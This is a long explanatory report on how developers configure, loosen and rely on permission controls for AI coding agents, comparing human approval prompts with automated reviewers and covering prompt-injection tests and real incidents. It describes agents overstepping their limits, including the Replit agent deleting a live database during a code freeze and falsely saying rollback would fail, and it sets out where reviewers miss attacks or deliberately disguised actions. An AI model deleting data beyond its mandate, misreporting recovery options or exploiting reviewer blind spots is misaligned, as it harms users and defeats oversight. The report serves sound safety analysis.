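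Of the 107 respondents, 50.5% said they set limits on the agent in advance, through configuration or skills, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. People could choose both, and the two are compatible. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. About a fifth (20.6%) said they approved requests by default, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each request.

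The survey can't establish that half of all practitioners set limits in advance. If they do, the picture of teams running agents exactly as installed is too bleak. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social networks, and more than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People who volunteer for a survey about agent permissions may well care about the subject more than most developers do. Respondents also described their own habits, and "limits" could mean anything from a sentence in a context file to a sandbox. The survey didn't record company size or which tool each person used, so it can't show whether large firms are stricter than small ones.

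The interviews provide a little more information about companies, since 13 of the 18 interviewees worked at firms with over 500 employees. One described restrictions that seem to apply to a whole team: "there are directories you can't touch, or commands you can't play with". Others mentioned safeguards their employers provided.

Employer controls of this kind mostly don't show up in the repository data. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Managed settings aren't part of a project's code, so even a researcher who searched every Garner Health repository for settings files could conclude that the company had never changed the defaults.

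## Why do so few teams configure their agents?

Most teams leave out the controls that restrict an agent. Many write instructions for it, and many individuals loosen its permissions to get fewer approval prompts, but few add hooks or deny rules. A good explanation has to cover both why teams skip restrictions and why individuals loosen permissions. Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of teams for their reasons, so some of the explanations below rest on data about coding agents and others on research into quite different decisions.

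### People keep defaults

People tend to keep the option already selected for them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something, such as a retirement savings plan, with people who had to opt out of it.

Pre-selecting an option shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where the choice was yes or no, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. But results varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets, no significant effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two.

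Researchers disagree about how much publication bias inflates figures like these. If studies that find no effect stay unpublished, the average of the published ones is too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own data for this bias and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They advised caution, though, because such checks can mislead when results vary this much.

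The main dispute is about "nudges" in general, which include defaults, reminders and other ways of steering a choice. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues estimated their average effect size at 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, the adjustment lowered their estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, which leaves open whether defaults have much effect.

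Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, reject both averages because they combine things as different as bedtime text messages and larger portions of pasta. They consider default effects real, and suggest that researchers may not study them because the answer is already known. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean, although 91% of the observed effects were positive. It calculates that the positive effects in the model Maier and colleagues used still average 0.26. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the positive effects would have a positive average even if the overall average were zero.

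Defaults often seem to matter, but we can't safely predict an effect of 0.68 in a new setting. Jachimowicz and colleagues finished searching for studies in May 2017, so none of the studies they included involved today's coding agents. Two of the mechanisms they discuss could plausibly apply. Developers may read a default as the vendor's advice, especially when Cursor labels one "recommended", and keeping a default takes no effort. But keeping a default does take effort when it interrupts people all day, and by June 2026 a large share of Claude Code users had moved away from such a default.

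### Configuration is costly and unclear

In February 2026, Galster and colleagues counted eight mechanisms for configuring an agent from a repository: context files, settings, skills, subagents (helper agents with their own instructions), commands (shortcuts for saved prompts), hooks, rules and MCP servers. No tool supported all eight. Most of these mechanisms are for instructing the agent or giving it new abilities, so a team that wants to restrict its agent first has to work out which ones can restrict it.

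The team then has to repeat the work for each tool. Hooks go in `.claude/settings.json` for Claude Code, `.github/hooks/` for Copilot, `.cursor/hooks.json` for Cursor and `.gemini/settings.json` for Gemini. The same word can also mean different things in different tools. Cursor's "rules" are instructions for the model, but a rules file in Codex can let commands run outside the sandbox. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents used at least two AI tools for coding, counting ordinary chatbots.

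Configuring even one tool can be complicated. Cursor reads instructions for its reviewer from `permissions.json` and limits for its sandbox from `sandbox.json`. Each file can exist in both the developer's home directory and the project. Cursor combines the two `permissions.json` files, but ignores both if the team has set its own configuration in a web dashboard. The project's `sandbox.json` takes priority over the developer's, and team policies apply on top. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed wanted a single place to see which permissions were active. In their survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer-grained controls, which would probably mean more settings.

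Sometimes a setting doesn't do what its label suggests. In February 2026, a Cursor user posted a bug report titled *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*. Cursor wrote that in this mode, tools that couldn't run in the sandbox would "respect the allowlist or ask for approval", and the allowlist appeared directly below that description. The user left the list empty, expecting a prompt for every command, but the agent ran commands without asking. A Cursor employee replied that this was a known issue, that the sandbox was meant to replace the allowlist, and that the interface was confusing.

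In *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, another user reported that the agent had started running `git reset` and `git checkout` unprompted after an update, although neither was on the allowlist. Both commands can discard a developer's unsaved changes, and a sandbox that allows writes to the project won't necessarily stop them. The user also said that a separate setting requiring confirmation for such commands had disappeared. Staff gave the same explanation and offered a workaround. In May, Cursor merged the sandbox mode into its Allowlist mode.

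These users tried to configure their agent and, for a while, had less protection than they thought. Two forum threads can't show how many others had the same problem, or whether it put anyone off configuring. Galster and colleagues suggest that novelty and effort explain why few repositories use the more advanced mechanisms, but they studied files and didn't ask developers. Their explanation does fit the popularity of context files, which anyone can write in plain English. The complexity is well documented for coding agents, but its effect on teams' behaviour is an inference.

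### The benefit is hard to see, and often nobody owns the setting

When a hook works, usually nothing happens. Suppose a set of controls takes 12 hours a year from each developer in upkeep and mistaken blocks, and prevents an accident that would take 1,000 hours from one developer in 50. The controls save an average of 20 hours per developer, so they are worth having. But 49 out of 50 developers would have had no accident that year even without the controls, so from their own experience the controls look like a waste of 12 hours.

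If this is the reason, we would expect people to tighten their settings after something goes wrong. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview study, describes one developer who removed his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees became more cautious just from reading "horror stories" about agents.

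The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that hearing about other people's accidents usually isn't enough to get developers to configure their agents. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about risks such as leaked secrets and unsafe commands. But when the researchers tested 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard, such as restricting the agent's access, they found no significant association in any. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which came first, though. Concern was associated with some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details from a prompt, which a developer can do without configuring the agent.

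Responsibility for the settings may also be unclear. Developers have a reason to loosen them because they feel every interruption. The security team, which may have to deal with a leaked password, has a reason to tighten them but may not know what they are. This is a common-sense argument, and there is little direct evidence for it among teams that use coding agents.

The closest evidence is again from Wu and colleagues, who asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that teams should agree on which actions need approval and who checks the results, rather than leave permissions to individual habit. The advice is sensible, but the 27.6% figure doesn't prove that habit is responsible, because the respondents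 lived in 25 countries and presumably worked for many employers, so some of the differences between them could reflect company policy.

### Leaving a good default alone

Some teams may have looked at the default and decided it was fine. Cursor's documentation says, "Configuration is not required for Auto-review to work well." In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called its earlier default of asking before every edit and command "purposefully conservative".

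The automated reviewer in Claude Code is conservative in a different way. Until a team configures it, it trusts only the working directory and the project's existing remote repositories. It blocks a write to the team's own cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted. Anthropic says this list is the only field most organisations need to set. A team that never fills it in will get some unnecessary blocks, but it won't have exposed anything by leaving the list blank. One exception is a team that releases automatically from the main branch, because the reviewer normally allows pushes there.

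Writing your own rules can also make things worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action themselves, and some left the decisions to a model. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

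The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later, and then they often said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time spent wasn't reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting them.

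None of the participants had a professional software background, and the tasks were everyday ones like email and shopping. A developer who writes a deny rule for one dangerous command is making a much firmer decision than someone who chooses "ask" for all deletions. The experiment is a reason to doubt that configuring an agent is always better than not configuring it, but it doesn't show that developers should keep their defaults. The vendors' statements do concern coding agents, but each vendor is describing its own product.

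Good defaults also can't fully explain the earlier counts. Hooks were already rare in public repositories in March, before Cursor recommended its reviewer or Anthropic made its own the default. Claude Code's default at the time was cautious, but many people were turning off its prompts, which they wouldn't have done if they were satisfied with it.

### Why changes usually loosen the controls

The evidence on loosening permissions is mostly about coding agents. In *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts* (Visual Studio Magazine, March 2026), the journalist David Ramel asked an agent to fetch a blog post, draft a 700-word article, find a software repository and check the word count with scripts. Under the default permissions, the agent stopped for approval nine times in one run and 13 times in another, in some cases to recheck the word count. "That can get old real fast,"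 Ramel wrote. The two looser modes removed the approval prompts altogether.

This was one journalist doing an editorial task, so we can't infer from it how often a programmer would be interrupted. OpenAI's internal snapshot, which had about one stop in 14 actions, is a better guide for Codex. Each stop could leave the agent idle until the developer came back.

Trębacz and colleagues say this friction, often over a simple script or network call, drives users to grant full access and write overly broad rules. They found one user who had pre-approved a command that starts another Codex agent with its checks off. The researchers saw the rules in OpenAI's traffic, but they inferred that frustration was the reason for them.

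Anthropic also says that some developers bypass permission checks. Gomes and McPeak make a similar case for Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, and add that people stop reading prompts that come too often. All three companies were promoting an automated reviewer as the solution. Salerno and colleagues, who had no product to promote, heard much the same from an interviewee. This person had to click something "every 10 seconds", sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions, and said that constant approval "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

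The design of the permission prompt probably makes this worse. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" just when a developer is tired of being asked, but it has no equivalent reminder to add restrictions. Developers have to think of a restriction themselves, find the right file and test the result. An annoyed developer is also more tempted by a broad rule than a narrow one, because it prevents more future prompts.

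Developers don't seem to object to limits themselves. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make people give their agents more autonomy, 34% of the 175 usable answers mentioned boundaries, such as permissions and protection for sensitive data. One respondent wanted to decide what the agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". A sandbox or a deny rule fits that request better than an approval prompt does.

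### What would tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Source of the evidence | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People keep defaults | Other fields | New users' permission modes change when the vendor changes the default, and stay changed |
| Configuration is costly and unclear | Coding agents, for the complexity; inference, for its effect | More teams use hooks when a tool offers ready-made ones |
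| The benefit is hard to see | Coding agents, with mixed results | Teams add controls soon after a loss of their own |
| Nobody owns the setting | Mostly inference | Similar teams have more controls when a named person is responsible for them |
| The default is good enough | Vendors' statements and an experiment outside coding | Teams with riskier projects configure more, and the others have few incidents |
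| Friction leads to loosening | Coding agents | Fewer new users choose bypass mode when prompts become rarer |

Claude Code's change of default in 2026 could help test whether developers keep the settings they are given or choose the ones they want. Anthropic switched the Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode before Enterprise, so otherwise similar developers had different defaults for some weeks. If people keep the default, new users on those three plans should have used auto mode far more than new Enterprise users did. Many Enterprise users should have turned it on wherever their administrators allowed it if they wanted fewer prompts.

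The comparison would have to leave out developers who had already chosen a starting mode. It would also have to account for differences between the plans, because Enterprise customers may have stricter policies and more people to enforce them. Anthropic could reduce that problem by comparing each plan's new users before and after that plan switched.

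## Do approval prompts work, and do automated reviewers do better?

Many developers have loosened their settings to avoid approval prompts. They may have given up less protection than it seems, because people catch few of the dangerous commands they are asked to approve. In Anthropic's test, the 1,053 participants refused about one dangerous command in seven, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked nearly nine in ten. Automated reviewers do much worse when a request leaves it unclear what the agent may touch, which is one reason for a person to check high-stakes production changes.

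### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts editing. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

The 97% doesn't show this by itself. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. People can also reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because it is unsafe. Approval prompts should be judged by how people respond to the rare dangerous ones.

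Developers' accounts suggest that they pay uneven attention to permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read the requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. More than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But a third said they had become less careful over time, a decline known as approval fatigue. One interviewee "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

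Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers in their survey often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. An approval prompt often shows only a command, so the developer has to work out what it will do.

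### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

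| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers were little use as a backup. Of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed, they caught six.

They also got worse as the session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline could have another cause, since people who click quickly may also get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Still, the drop is large and fits what developers say about themselves.

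Fatigue can't be the whole problem, though, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts would probably help, but judging by these figures, they wouldn't make people good at spotting danger.

The setting could have biased the result either way. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, so a developer with a real database at stake might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a reviewer's score means little without a measure of how often it blocks harmless actions. And a clearly dangerous command inserted into an ordinary coding session may be easier for a reviewer to catch than an action that almost fits the request.

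People did much better in Yan's experiment with everyday tasks. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the user's request. The prompts were in plain language, such as a description of a $25 airport lounge pass the assistant was about to buy. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the request, or about one in every two or three prompts. We can't tell whether the plain language or the frequency of problems mattered more, but both are missing from ordinary coding, where the prompts are technical and the actions are nearly always harmless.

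Yan's results also show that an overreaching action can still go ahead after an automated reviewer refers it to a person. In another group, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

### How the reviewers decide

The reviewers for coding agents mostly avoid this by first returning a blocked action to the agent with a reason, so that it can look for a safer way to do the job. They differ in which actions they review and what information they receive about those actions.

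According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode first applies the user's permission rules, then exempts file reads and project edits, and sends whatever is left to the reviewer. The reviewer works in two stages, which Anthropic described in March. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions that pass this check run, and for the rest the model reasons through the same material before deciding. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut that to 0.4%. However, on a set of 52 real overeager actions, adding the slower check raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

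After repeated blocks, an interactive session returns to manual approval. If a non-interactive run has nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work. In March, Claude Code ended the run instead.

Codex's reviewer handles a narrower set of actions because most never leave the sandbox. In the internal snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 in 10,000 actions would reach the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. That reduces interruptions from 720 to three, but the snapshot can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

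If the Codex reviewer denies three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50, Codex stops the agent's current turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. According to OpenAI, the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again.

Gomes and McPeak reported in June that Cursor's reviewer blocked around 4% of the actions it reviewed, and that about 7% of chats had at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, plus invented cases such as an agent touching production data. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so it is unclear what share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches.

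The three vendors' block rates aren't comparable. Cursor's 4% is the share of reviewed actions that were blocked, including those blocked correctly. Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that were blocked, and it counts many actions that skipped the reviewer.

An automated reviewer's mistakes depend partly on what it can read. Requests to Anthropic's reviewer leave out the results of the agent's tool calls, so text planted in a web page can't reach the reviewer that way. But the reviewer may then lack the information to tell what a command refers to. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a list of jobs and picks one, the reviewer receives the job's number but not the list showing whose job it is. Codex's reviewer does receive tool outputs, and Cursor's can open project files, for example to read a script before the agent runs it. Both have more information as a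 result, but they are also exposed to text an attacker may have written.

### How much the reviewers miss

A reviewer's miss rate depends heavily on the actions in the test. Claude Code's reviewer has the most published results.

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer (2026) | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions it allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions (March) | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out (March) | 5.7% |
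| Red-team attacks, before and after changes (August) | 12%, then 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study (August) | 11% |
| 24 actions under ambiguous requests (November) | 54% |

The March figure of 17% is a useful starting point because it comes from real actions, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to a force push. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

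The red-team figures come from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Since Anthropic couldn't tune the reviewer to these attacks, the improvement is probably real. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find the reviewer's weak points.

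OpenAI's results are similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection in three attack categories. When they added other categories, such as destructive deletion, the denial rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions.

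#### When the request leaves something out

The 54% in the table comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the vendors. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (Alibaba's coding agent) 128 operations tasks, including cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. For example, a request might ask the agent to delete old files from certain experiments without saying that it may delete only the user's own.

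Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions. None of the three was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one.

These rates are very poor, but 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output, so a person with the same information could easily have made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change, such as only one user's files within a particular component. On the same recorded actions, the miss rates were 67% to 92% in a repeat of the original test and 8% to 26% with the added sentence. False blocks fell to 2% or 3%.

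Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any request that reached the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran every task with the scope stated from the start, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas a developer in a hurry will leave things out. Even so, adding "only delete my own files" to a request takes very little effort.

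A clear rule doesn't guarantee that an automated reviewer will block actions that break it. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation but approved 16 of them anyway, mostly explaining that the action was small or reversible. In Claude Code, a boundary such as "don't push" counts as a reason to block, but the reviewer rereads the conversation for each decision, so the boundary can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

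#### When the command hides its effects

A reviewer can understand the request and still miss what a project's own scripts will do. For example, `make clean` normally deletes files left over from a build, but in a badly written project it could delete source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks the agent to run also destroys a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, not much below the 71.6% for the same agent with no reviewer.

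They then replaced the reviewer with their own system, Caper. It runs the command in a container with no network access and gives a model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Harm fell to 6.9%, and this version of Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless twins.

The test substituted other models, so 62.7% isn't the rate for Claude Code as Anthropic ships it. The researchers also designed both the benchmark and the winning system. But the agent and the reviewing model were the same in both runs, so most of the improvement probably came from observing the command's effects. Caper is limited for production work because it can undo changes only inside its container. It can't safely try out a deployment or a write to a remote database, so it has to block the network and judge the attempt without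 seeing its effects.

### Evidence from real sessions

Laboratory tests can't measure how often serious harm happens in practice. To get a better estimate, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only sessions whose account holders had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of seven out of ten meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

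Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, at that level or above, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so these percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session or show which mode is safer. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

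The users weren't randomly assigned either. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. Some people may have kept manual approval because they worked on production systems, where a mistake does more damage. The comparison is mildly encouraging for auto mode but weaker evidence than the tester study, in which people and the reviewer judged the same commands.

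### The prompt injection test

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare how Claude Code and Codex handle prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Both tools used the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs built, so the test didn't include any protections in the vendors' own browser extensions.

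None of the attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the two reviewers than it may appear, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, attacks against them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's reviewer made a much larger measurable difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. A team choosing a tool would still care about the lower overall rate, whichever part of the system produced it.

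Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks were new to all the tested models. The tested versions were from July 17, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. A perfect score on 72 scenarios also doesn't show that the reviewer would stop an attacker who keeps adapting to it.

### When a person should still decide

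All three vendors warn against trusting their reviewers completely. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Cursor warns that its reviewer can allow a call the user would have blocked. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands. They add that the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

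Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. This doesn't necessarily conflict with its recent study, in which testers missed most dangerous commands, because the testers were answering a stream of prompts during other work rather than sitting down to check a single change such as a database migration. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was a big improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully.

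A person would probably add something to automated review, because many of the reviewers' errors come from guessing what the user meant to allow, which the user already knows. A production change can also do enough damage to justify several minutes of checking. Developers seem to want this check too, since 65% of those in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

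Some engineers already use an automated reviewer for routine work and check the rest themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes two of them. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, normally uses auto mode, but switches it off for work on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving technology company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, sometimes overnight, but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' pull requests before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction with auto mode isn't evidence that it is safe.

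Even fresh testers did badly, so the person approving an action needs to see more than the command. That could be a diff for a code change, or the output of `terraform plan` for infrastructure, which lists what a change would create, alter or destroy. It also helps if nobody has to remember to switch modes. In Claude Code, a team can use an "ask" rule to require a person's approval for `terraform apply` and leave test runs to the automated reviewer.

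## What has gone wrong on real codebases?

In the best-documented accidents with coding agents, the agent deleted live data or infrastructure it had no need to touch. The people involved rarely say which permission mode the agent was in, though they say much more about what it could access and whether they got their data back. None of the four accidents below clearly involved a bypass mode. A fifth incident was an attack on developers through their coding tools, and Anthropic has described several smaller cases among its own staff.

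### Replit: a code freeze that didn't hold

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform that hosts software written by its AI agent. He wanted a user interface for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog's repost of a press article. He then told the agent to freeze the code, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts.

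Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". There is no sign that Lemkin had loosened a setting. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the agent rather than a lock on the database, so it depended on the model following it. A separate development database would have protected the production one, and Replit began separating the two automatically within days.

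The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. Statements like these are weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without an accurate record of why it acted. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known this, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database.

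### Amazon: an outage with two explanations

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment" (quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). It isn't clear what the engineers had asked Kiro to do.

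Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's report, the engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

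These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A misconfigured role (a set of cloud permissions) explains why the deletion could succeed, but not why Kiro would delete an environment, if the Financial Times is right that it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, though a person might not have chosen such a drastic fix.

The engineer's cloud permissions were clearly too broad, but Amazon's statement doesn't settle whether Kiro's approval prompts were on. A role without permission to delete that environment would have prevented the deletion either way. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

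### DataTalks.Club: an old Terraform file

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) describes an accident that centered on the state file of Terraform, an infrastructure tool. The file lists the resources Terraform manages, and Terraform uses it to determine what to create or delete.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a small website to AWS. He put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform of DataTalks.Club, his teaching community, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. On the evening of February 26, 2026, the following happened:

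1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.
2. He asked the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line program.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
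4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy` because that would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command destroyed the course platform.

The deletion destroyed the servers, the network, a database with two and a half years of student work, and the database's automated snapshots. One table held 1,943,200 rows. For a faster response, Grigorev bought a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS support found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

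This was mainly an honest mistake. Grigorev had asked the agent to delete things, and it misjudged what the command would delete. He doesn't name the permission mode, but he mentions a Terraform auto-approve option, which skips Terraform's own confirmation. He now lets the agent generate plans but runs every command himself.

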